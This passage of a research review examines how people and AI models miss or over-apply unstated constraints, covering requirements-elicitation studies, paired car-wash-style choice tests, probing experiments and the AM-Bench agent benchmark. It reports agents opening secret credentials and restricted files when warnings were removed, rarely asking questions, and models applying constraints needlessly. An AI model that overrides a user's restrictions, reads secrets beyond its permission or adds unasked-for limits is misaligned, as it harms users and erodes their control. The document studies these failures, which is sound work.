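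The evidence on knowledge of the field is also mixed. Previous studies had found that analysts gather information more easily in a familiar field, but in experiments by Aranda and colleagues, analysts usually reported a smaller share of the elements of the familiar problem than of the unfamiliar one. Aranda and colleagues suspect this was because the familiar problem, a messaging process, was more complicated. Their experiments can't separate the effects of familiarity and complexity, because the familiar problem was always the more complicated one.

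Analysts omitted some information even after receiving it. In two further studies, 24 participants listened to a recording that described the whole problem, and could replay any part within a 20-minute limit. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the same material. For messaging, the reports contained 35 percent of the elements, but participants identified 71 percent in the questionnaire. For recycling, the figures were 56 and 67 percent.

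These differences probably overstate how much the participants knew but failed to write down, because a questionnaire prompts recall and people who use messaging applications could have answered some questions without the recording. Even so, the studies suggest that a gap in a finished document is poor evidence that its writer lacked the information, and the same is true when the writer is an AI assistant.

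### Confusion as a source of questions

Analysts can also discover a hidden requirement by accident, when something the customer says puzzles them. Ferrari and colleagues studied ambiguity and tacit knowledge in 34 interviews with 18 customers, seven of them software engineers and 11 experts in other fields. One of the researchers played the analyst in every interview. The team collected 232 remarks that he had found ambiguous and examined what he had learned by clarifying each one.

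In one interview, the customer wanted a system that would tell passengers how long they had to wait for the next bus and connect the waiting time to the position of the bus. The analyst couldn't see why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the position, so he asked. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was just far away or stuck in traffic, because if it was stuck, he might choose another way to travel. He had not mentioned this purpose before, and a developer unaware of it could have left out the position as unnecessary.

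Another customer wanted an automatic baby swing and asked for "something that can change", because her daughter found new movements relaxing. The analyst thought she meant a change in the swing's speed and asked nothing further. He realized that he had misunderstood her only later, when they were discussing the controls and she mentioned sequences of movements in different directions. He might never have found out if the controls had not come up.

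Of the ambiguities in the interviews, 75 percent led to tacit knowledge when the interviewees were software engineers and 84 percent when they were other experts. Most of the other ambiguities revealed something neither person had been aware of. The software engineers had mostly left out requirements they wrongly assumed were clear from the conversation, while the other experts had mostly left out facts about their own fields. A property appraiser, for example, had not explained that her valuations covered the rent a building could earn as well as its selling price.

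These percentages cover only the ambiguities that the analyst noticed, so they don't show what share of all the hidden requirements came to light. The researchers classified the cases themselves while developing their theory, and they say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study. They also point out that ambiguity can't reveal missing information when the customer says nothing connected to it. In the email example, the user's request to forward the thread contains no puzzling word that could lead the assistant to ask about the pricing comments.

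An AI assistant's broad knowledge could lead it to miss details that a human analyst might ask about. In the interviews with experts from other fields, the most common source of ambiguity was language that the analyst could not interpret, often because he did not know a technical term. When the art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", the analyst had to ask what it was, and so learned how the historian attributed paintings to artists. A language model could probably interpret the term without asking, which would save the user an explanation but also remove an occasion to learn how this particular user applies the method. An assistant may need to ask about such details even when the user's words are clear.

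### Finding omissions in a written specification

Once analysts have written a specification, reviewers can check it for *omission defects*, in which needed information is missing. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested how well different ways of reading help reviewers find faults. They divided omissions by what was missing: functionality (what the system should do), performance requirements, information about the environment, or interfaces. They contrasted these with faults of commission, in which the document contains ambiguous or inconsistent information, incorrect or extra functionality, or material in the wrong section.

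The participants were 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. They inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. Each reviewer searched a document alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to agree on a list of faults.

Each team used one of three methods. Reviewers using the *ad hoc* method received the list of fault types and looked for faults however they liked. *Checklist* reviewers also received detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, such as whether the document clearly defines all interfaces. In the *scenario* method, each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. One reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functionality, and the third for missing or ambiguous functionality.

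Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professionals at Lucent Technologies because students may not behave like working developers. They published the results under the same main title. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams found in each experiment.

| Document | Reviewers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Students | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
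| Water level | Professionals | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Cruise control | Students | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Cruise control | Professionals | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The scenario method did best in every row, even though its procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The checklist did no better than letting reviewers use their own methods, and the professionals did worse with it. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and don't tell reviewers how to find the answers. A reviewer who reads "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" may look only at the interfaces in the document and conclude that they are, whereas a procedure gives the reviewer specific steps to follow.

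The replication makes it less likely that the scenario method's advantage was limited to students. But the professionals' lower scores don't show that professionals are worse reviewers than students. There were only six professional teams, so each of their figures in the table is an average of two teams. Both specifications were also written mostly in a formal notation that was not standard in industry.

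Team meetings did not improve the results. On average, the professional teams first noticed 5.0 percent of the faults at the meeting, but failed to record another 6.7 percent that one of their members had already found. For the student teams, the figures were 3.9 and 7.2 percent. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers may have let colleagues talk them out of a fault, or may have been unable to reconstruct it. Someone who has noticed an omission may therefore drop it if a colleague gives a plausible reason why it doesn't matter.

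The scenario method's success is limited evidence that it helps reviewers find omissions. Only one of its three procedures targeted missing information, and that one covered missing and ambiguous functionality together. No procedure targeted missing performance requirements, missing interfaces or missing information about the environment. The detection rates in the table also combine omissions with faults of commission, and the replication did not analyze omissions separately. We can't tell from these results how much of the method's advantage came from finding omissions.

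The scores also leave out any omission that the researchers themselves missed, because they counted the faults they could find in the documents instead of planting their own. If the cruise control's customer had wanted a feature that the document neither stated nor hinted at, no reviewer could have received credit for finding the omission. Even for known faults, the best result in the table is 57 percent, so the student teams using scenarios missed about 18 of the 42 in the water-level document.

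### What applies to AI assistants

The analysts and reviewers in these experiments knew they were supposed to gather requirements or find faults. Users usually ask an AI assistant for a product, such as an email or a report, and the assistant can produce it without anyone considering what the request leaves out. The human detection rates are therefore not estimates of how often assistants miss constraints. An assistant might do worse because it isn't looking for them, or better because it knows more about the subject.

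Human analysts can also spend more time asking questions than an assistant with a small task can. A half-hour interview is a small part of a software project that lasts for months, but it takes far longer than forwarding an email by hand. The assistant can reasonably ask one or two questions at most, so its choice of questions matters more. Asking for more detail on familiar subjects would increase the total number of requirements, but it would be a poor use of those questions.

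The advantage of specific procedures over general reminders is more likely to carry over to assistants, though researchers need to test this directly. Before forwarding a thread, an assistant could ask itself whether anything is missing, which is like using a vague checklist. Or it could identify each recipient and consider, for each message, whether its sender would want that recipient to read it. The second approach would draw its attention to the pricing comments even if it had not already suspected a problem. But it would not help with a different constraint, such as a promise to send the thread only after a contract is signed.

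A human reviewer with two hours can follow only a few procedures, but an AI assistant could run dozens of narrow checks on the same draft. If all the checks used the same model, they might miss the same things, much as the analysts in Madrid tended to overlook the same elements. Giving each check a different procedure should reduce this overlap, but repeating one general check might not.

More checks would also produce more false alarms. Porter and Votta's detection rates count the real faults a team found, with no penalty for false alarms. In a software project, the specification's author can easily dismiss a false alarm. An assistant that acts on one without telling the user may delete a paragraph the user needed, and one that reports every suspicion may give the user a long list of questions about a two-line email.

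## Choice experiments with a hidden constraint

A model can miss a hidden constraint that applies or obey one that doesn't. The simplest experiments offer the model two actions. An obvious cue favors one, and an unstated condition requires the other, as in the car wash question. The model can't ask a question or look anything up, so these experiments test only whether it infers a constraint that is common knowledge.

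### What a single question can show

Wunderlich required each of 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive", the correct answer. He then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right only some of the time. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten.

Some of the right answers had nothing to do with the constraint. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the single try, arguing that walking pollutes more because it burns calories and producing food uses energy. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

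The mistake is common among people too, at least when they have little reason to think carefully. The data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5 percent correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category, "implicit physical constraint", includes a question about whether to walk or sail to a dock where the user's boat needs repairs. The models averaged 40.0 percent in this category, tied for the lowest of any category. GPT-4o scored 0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 percent.

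These figures are rough because the category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals correspond to three, which would give each model only 15 answers in the category. If so, when the models could reason at length before answering, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer. Tang also had no human control group.

### Pairing each question with its opposite

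A model's answer of "drive" may reflect the fact that the car must be at the car wash, or only a general bias toward driving. Li and colleagues separate these explanations by asking each question in two versions. The constraint applies in the *Active* version, and they edit one fact to remove it in the *Removed* version. In one pair, they change a single word, replacing a couch with a lamp. The couch is too heavy to carry but the lamp isn't, so the better action changes.

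They call the action that the constraint requires the *constraint-heavy* action. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses it in the Active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses it in the Removed version. The model's *selectivity* is

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that ignores the constraint has S = 0, whichever action it usually chooses.

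Suppose a test has 100 pairs about getting purchases home, and one model recommends hiring a van every time. It gets all 100 Active questions right, so a test without the Removed versions would give it a perfect score. But it also recommends a van for every light item in the Removed versions, so its p_A and p_R are both 1 and its selectivity is 0. A second model recommends the van for 90 of the heavy items and 10 of the light ones. It scores only 90 percent on the Active questions, but its selectivity is 0.8. A test without the Removed versions would wrongly rank the first model above the second.

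The two kinds of error have names. *Under-activation* is missing a constraint that applies, and its rate is 1 − p_A. *Over-activation* is applying a constraint that isn't there, and its rate is p_R. If we average the accuracy on the two versions, we get

½(p_A + 1 − p_R)

Accuracy on the Active questions exceeds this average by

½(over-activation − under-activation)

An unpaired test therefore overstates a model's performance whenever the model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. The overstatement is ½(1 − 0), or 50 percentage points, for the model that always hires a van, and zero for the second model, because its two error rates are equal.

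### How distance competes with the constraint

Li and colleagues also studied what happens as the cue gets stronger or weaker. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. Their score is the natural logarithm of the odds of walking:

s = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and +2.2 means walking is about nine times as likely as driving. The scores cover 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, for both a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

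The car wash score fell with distance in every model, along a curve shaped like the one for the coffee shop, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. If the constraint had determined the decision, the score would have stayed below zero at every distance and varied little. The constraint did lower the whole curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model, but six of the seven models still did not prefer driving at short range. They switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

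The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. At 10 meters, it scored +0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored +4.6 and +2.7. The constraint shifted the two models' scores by fairly similar amounts, −2.5 and −2.0 on average. The larger model got the car wash right mainly because it had little preference for walking even without the constraint.

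A curve can slope without the model making a mistake, since a longer distance is one more reason to drive. The model answers wrongly only where the curve is on the wrong side of zero. In another sweep, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed. The scores again followed the cue, but five of the six models tested chose the right business at every price. A model can therefore weigh a constraint against other considerations, instead of treating it as decisive, and still answer correctly, though it is at risk of error when the competing cue is strong.

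### Results across many scenarios

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts covering their five families of constraint and gave them to 14 models. On the 142 basic questions in which a constraint applied, the models averaged 84.2 percent accuracy. They averaged only 61.5 percent on presence constraints, such as the car wash, compared with between 82 and 93 percent on the other families. Accuracy also fell as cues got stronger. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, it was 84.3 percent with the weakest cue, 76.1 percent with the medium one and 70.0 percent with the strongest.

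This set was less suitable for measuring over-activation. The researchers had rewritten the scenarios to remove the constraint, but the rewriting often changed a lot else too. They audited 100 pairs of original and rewritten scenarios, and only four met their later standard for a minimal edit. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average.

They then built a stricter set, CORE-100, from 141 candidate scenarios. Five trained annotators rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred scenarios passed. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026.

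| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
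| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them. Over-activation ranged from 12 to 39 percent, compared with 10 percent for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the Active questions but came fourth in selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, since the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters had agreed.

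Models again missed presence constraints most often, in 27 percent of answers, compared with at most 8 percent for any other family. In one scenario, the user's car needs new tires and the shop that fits them is just across the road. On average, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time. This breakdown was exploratory and covers only 16 presence scenarios, but it agrees with the results from the larger set.

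Selectivity weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but over-applied 18.4 percent of them, while DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6 percent and over-applied 12.1 percent. If constraints apply half the time, Claude's answers do less damage overall when missing a constraint is more than about 1.75 times as bad as obeying one needlessly. In the email example, where sending the pricing comments was 20 times as bad as removing them needlessly, Claude's errors would be much safer. Users might prefer DeepSeek's when obeying a constraint needlessly is expensive, as when they hire a van to move a lamp.

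### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several researchers have tried to make models notice the constraint by changing the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no added instructions, the model never chose driving, the correct answer. With a role description and an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result (the STAR framework used in job interviews), it chose driving 17 times. When told instead where the user was and that the car was parked in the driveway, it chose driving only six times.

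Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step, in which the model had to write down the goal before choosing. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. This is useful evidence because it connects the correct choice to the constraint.

The effect depends on what else the prompt contains. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the STAR instruction alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt from a working product, accuracy was between 0 and 30 percent. Neither study included an errand for which walking was the right answer, so the results don't rule out that the instruction also made the models recommend driving when nobody needed the car.

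Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced an improvement in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction, a small gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

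The results for the instruction to list conditions show how an unpaired test can mislead. On the 500-prompt set, the instruction raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8 to 74.8 percent, but on CORE-100 it left the model's Active score almost unchanged and raised over-activation by 5 percentage points. After listing everything the goal might require, a model may be more inclined to act on something in the list, whether or not it matters. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 31 points and barely changed its Active score.

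However, over-activation doesn't fully explain why the gains disappeared, because GPT-5.4 had improved on questions both with and without a constraint on the 500-prompt set. The sets also differ in their questions, answer formats and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

GPT-5.4 also had room to improve on CORE-100. It missed constraints only in the presence family, where it was right 47 percent of the time. A prompt that fixed those 16 scenarios would have raised its overall Active score by more than 8 points, but each instruction raised it by only 0.4. One possible reason is that CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line. A model that follows this format can't write out the conditions before it chooses, unless it does so in separate reasoning, and Jo's results suggest that writing the goal down first helped. These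 results are therefore good evidence against relying on a line added to the prompt, but weaker evidence against having a model write down what the goal requires before it answers.

### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Jo's experiment comes close to separating missing knowledge from unused knowledge. The STAR instruction contained no facts about cars, yet it changed the answer of a model that had failed 20 times out of 20. The knowledge that a car has to be present to be washed must already have been in the model. In Wunderlich's test, the same model mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash, but then chose walking.

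*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but carried on with the task in 44.0 percent of cases, and avoided the trap in only 27.1 percent. When the researchers removed the original task and asked about the underlying fact, models could often supply it. However, the researchers ran this check on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where it noticed nothing.

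In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for knowledge of the constraint inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number and uses the weighted sum to predict something about the prompt. If the predictions are accurate on new prompts, the hidden state contains information related to what the probe predicts.

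Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to tell Active prompts from Removed ones, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The best probe was 94.5 percent accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 percent accurate for GPT-OSS-20B. But the probes' output correlated only weakly with how strongly the models favored the right answer (0.125 and 0.224). They conclude that the models encode whether the constraint applies but don't reliably use this information when they choose.

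A simpler explanation is that the probes may have picked up differences in wording. Their scenarios came from the 500-prompt set, in which very few pairs were minimal. In one Active prompt, the user needs a car wash before a road trip, while in the matching Removed prompt, the user is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The researchers tested each probe on scenarios it hadn't seen during training, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing particular pairs, but it could still have learned patterns common to the rewritten prompts, such as greater length or more mentions of small objects.

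The results for individual layers fit this explanation. Early layers tend to represent the words themselves more than conclusions drawn from them. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe on layer 4 of 25 was already 87.5 percent accurate, almost as good as the best probe. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy reached 80 percent at layer 3 and then rose slowly until layer 27, so the later layers may have added something beyond wording. The weak correlation with the models' choices is also inconclusive, because we would expect it whether the models failed to use their knowledge or the probes detected something irrelevant to the choice.

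Even a probe that ignored wording might only detect whether the task is washing a car or buying a gift card, not whether the model has inferred where the car needs to be. A better test would be to train the probe on minimal pairs from one family of constraints and evaluate it on pairs from another. Success would be hard to explain by vocabulary, because a couch too heavy to carry has little in common with a car that must be at the car wash.

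*Activation patching* tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researchers ran each model on an *Explicit* prompt, which states the constraint outright, and saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then ran the model on the Active prompt and replaced its hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one. They measured the effect as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer, in nats.

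In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 nats on Active prompts, which multiplies the odds by about 600. On Removed prompts, it lowered the log-odds by only 0.84 nats. Simply copying the answer from the Explicit prompt should have pushed the Removed prompts strongly toward the wrong action, so the small drop supports the researchers' interpretation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the change on Active prompts was −0.07 nats, which is practically zero.

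However, the saved state came from a prompt that stated the constraint. The result for Qwen3-14B shows that the model can use a stated constraint, but it doesn't show that the model had silently inferred it from the Active prompt. The average log-odds were already positive before patching, at 1.4 nats, so we can't tell from the figure how many wrong answers the patch corrected.

The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. Stating the constraint in the prompt raised this model's accuracy from 76.5 to 94.1 percent, so the information does reach the decision by some route. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that the part of the model that makes the decision doesn't use the information, but patching one layer at one position may have missed that route. They acknowledge that patching several layers might work.

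### Conflicts between the two item sets

The probing study's scenario set, CORE100, is easy to confuse with the validated CORE-100. The probing study's data date from May 2026, and Li and colleagues fixed the analysis plan for the validated set in July. The teams overlap, and the later paper in effect corrects some of the earlier one's behavioral results.

Li, Krishnan and Padman classified models by their over-activation rate minus their under-activation rate. They called a model over-activating if the difference was above 10 percentage points, under-activating if it was below −10, and balanced otherwise. Nine models appear in both studies, and three of them change category if we apply the same rule to the validated results. GPT-OSS-120B moves from under-activating (−19) to over-activating (+11). GPT-5.4 (+3 to +22) and Qwen3-32B (about zero to +15) both move from balanced to over-activating.

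The validated set deserves more weight on this question because it consists of minimal pairs and uses a fixed rule to identify the model's choice. The change also weakens the earlier paper's division of models into two distinct kinds. That paper classed only two models as under-activating, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. On the validated set, GPT-OSS-120B usually over-applied the constraint in 19 scenarios and usually missed it in 14. The later study didn't test GPT-OSS-20B on that set.

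The two studies' results differ even more on prompting. In the earlier study, the same kinds of instruction reduced accuracy on Removed prompts by an average of 42 to 47 percentage points. In the later one, none of the three main instructions reduced it by more than 5 points on any of the four models. Step-by-step thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 40 points in the earlier study and 1 point in the later one.

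Grading may explain part of this gap, because the earlier study used a language model to judge the answers. Li and colleagues later gave another judge a description of the Active constraint while it graded Removed answers, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A judge that had only the question, the correct answer and the response made no such mistakes. It isn't clear that the earlier study's judge had this fault, and the study's scores without added instructions were much higher than such a judge would give. But the study's results for extended reasoning include an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible. The very large harms from prompting are best set aside until somebody repeats the experiment.

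### How far the problem persists in newer models

The best models of early 2026 had largely stopped making the original mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question in CORE-100 right, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 answered the car wash question correctly. Some of the improvement may have come from the car wash question becoming famous and entering the training data, but that can't fully explain the results of models that also did well on unfamiliar scenarios. Despite the question's fame, GPT-5.4 still missed about half of the presence questions in July.

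Newer models still fail on harder questions. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8 percent of the traps, up from 44.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5 percent, up from 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them. Every request also contains a trap, so we can't tell whether the newer models are better at recognizing which requests contain one or just suspect one more often.

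The evidence for the most recent models is less direct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer every question in a group correctly on repeated tries. The top scorer on this stricter measure reached 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

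Most of the remaining errors had little to do with hidden constraints. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 questions tested common sense and physical reasoning. The exam does show that a model that is almost always right can still occasionally fail on a slightly different version of the same question, as many models did with the car wash. It doesn't measure over-activation, which was the more common error in all ten models on CORE-100. A model could still make that error after it had learned to recommend driving to the car wash every time.

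## Agent tests in which a requirement is removed

The choice experiments gave a model two options but no way to act on either. An agent can open files, change records and send messages, so when it misses a constraint, it may do damage before anyone reads its answer. To study this, researchers take a task that agents can already do, delete one part of the instructions or make it vague, and let the agent work without a reply from the user.

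### How the tests work

The designers first write a full specification of the task, including its goal, materials and restrictions, and a program that scores each run against it. They then write versions in which one of these parts is vague or missing, and score runs on those versions against the full specification. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the missing part from the difficulty of the task, as with the paired questions in the choice experiments.

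These tests need separate scores for completion and compliance. Suppose three agents have to forward the email thread, and the designers have deleted the instruction to leave out the pricing comments. The first agent forwards everything, including the company's maximum price. The second asks what the vendor may see and waits, and the third crashes. A test that counts only fully correct results gives all three a zero, while a test that counts only finished work gives full marks to the agent that revealed the maximum price. With separate scores, that agent gets 1 for completion and 0 for compliance, and the other two each get 0 for completion and 1 for compliance. The designers also have to record questions to distinguish the agent that asked from the one that crashed.

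For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and writing a sales report, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a fully specified version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times on every version. This produced 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each of the seven conditions. Each run had a five-minute limit, and agents that asked a question got no reply.

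### What happened when a part was missing

The table gives the results as percentages of runs. The last column is an estimate of what the success rate would have been if the agents that asked had received an answer.

| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
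| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

With the constraints missing, agents finished the work about as often as with full instructions, but compliance fell from 98.7 to 4.7 percent. No run succeeded, because all of the roughly 2,230 finished runs broke a rule. The few compliant runs were all unfinished, which is why the success rate was zero rather than the 3.6 percent predicted by multiplying the average completion and compliance rates.

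A missing goal had the opposite effect. In the full version of a file-counting task, the agent is asked for the number of lines in a file. The goal-missing version names the file and lists some things to leave alone, but gives the agent nothing to do. In this condition, the agent obeyed the rules and left the task unfinished in 80.0 percent of runs, and it asked for clarification in nearly a third of all runs. The user can see that something is wrong because the result is missing.

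A vague goal is more likely to mislead an agent than a missing one. In the ambiguous version of the same task, the user asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. Huang and colleagues found that one configuration, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, used tools meant for a different goal in 72.8 percent of runs when the goal was ambiguous, compared with 27.2 percent when it was missing. When the goal was missing, the agent usually stopped before taking any final action. AM-Bench scores a run as incomplete unless it produces the result requested in the full version of the task, so an agent that confidently delivered some other summary would count as not having finished. The low completion scores for ambiguous goals may therefore partly reflect falsely complete outputs.

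To count as complete, an AM-Bench run must also include prescribed steps that a user might not care about. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted an access-log report that passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent hadn't listed the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard instead.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same access-log task 12 times, in two harnesses, with full or ambiguous constraints, and all 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical. The agent had read internal metadata and secret material in some of those runs but not others, and a user could tell which only from the log of its actions.

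Developers who compared only completion rates could also pick the wrong system. When constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower.

### Why the agents' questions would have recovered little

Agents that asked for clarification received no answer, so Huang and colleagues estimated how well they would have done with one. They replaced the outcome of each run in which an agent asked with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing.

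The second gain is small because agents rarely asked. Only 4.9 percent of runs contained a question, and the fully specified runs matching those succeeded 64.8 percent of the time, which comes to 3.2 percent of all runs. If every agent had asked, the same method would have given a success rate of 76.5 percent, equal to the rate with full instructions. The estimate is therefore evidence that agents rarely ask about missing constraints, but not that asking wouldn't help.

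Even 3.2 percent is probably an overestimate, because the method assumes that any question brings back all the missing information. An agent that asked about a file format, for example, would also learn which files it must not open. The method also ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six altered conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 3.0 percent of runs in OpenClaw.

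### Could the agents have known the rule?

AM-Bench marks an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody told it about. That is reasonable if a careful agent could have inferred the rule or found it, as with the price limit in the email thread. Whether the agents in this test could have done so depends on what the designers removed.

In the scheduling task mentioned earlier, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full version forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets. The description of the tool that fetches the validation packet repeats the warning and adds that the packet "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". The constraint-missing version drops both warnings, the tool's description becomes "Get the complete validation packet for this task", and the user's request now includes the suggestion to "use any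 readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this suggestion and opens the packet fails. It might recognize the credentials once it sees them, but by then it has broken the rule.

The instructions for writing these versions tell designers to remove warnings, give less detail about restricted tools and keep those tools available under plausible names. They also allow designers to encourage the agent to inspect such material. Some of the 48 tasks may still let an agent infer or discover the missing rule, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many. One restricted tool in the directory-permission task has "shadow_audit_packet" in its name, which might make a cautious agent hesitate. The meeting task offers much less of a hint.

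The results also suggest that the altered tasks steered agents toward the violation. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness called a restricted tool in 0.7 percent of fully specified runs and 99.3 percent of constraint-missing runs. All 20 combinations of model and harness had a success rate of zero when the constraints were missing, but we would expect some to do better than others if the test mainly measured judgment. About a third of runs succeeded when the constraints were ambiguous. In that version, the meeting task still told agents not to retrieve clearly secret material.

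The zero result is good evidence that these agents relied on written warnings to avoid restricted material, and that their completion scores didn't reflect the violations. But it is weak evidence about constraints that a sensible person would infer, and it is not an estimate of how often agents break users' unstated rules in ordinary work. A fairer test would delete the rule from the request but leave the warning in the tool's description, where an attentive agent could find it.

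### Filtering out unfair omissions

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the resulting variants to try to remove unfair ones. They classed a variant as *outcome-critical* if agents failed every time, *divergent* if agents sometimes succeeded and the outcomes varied, and *benign* if agents reliably succeeded.

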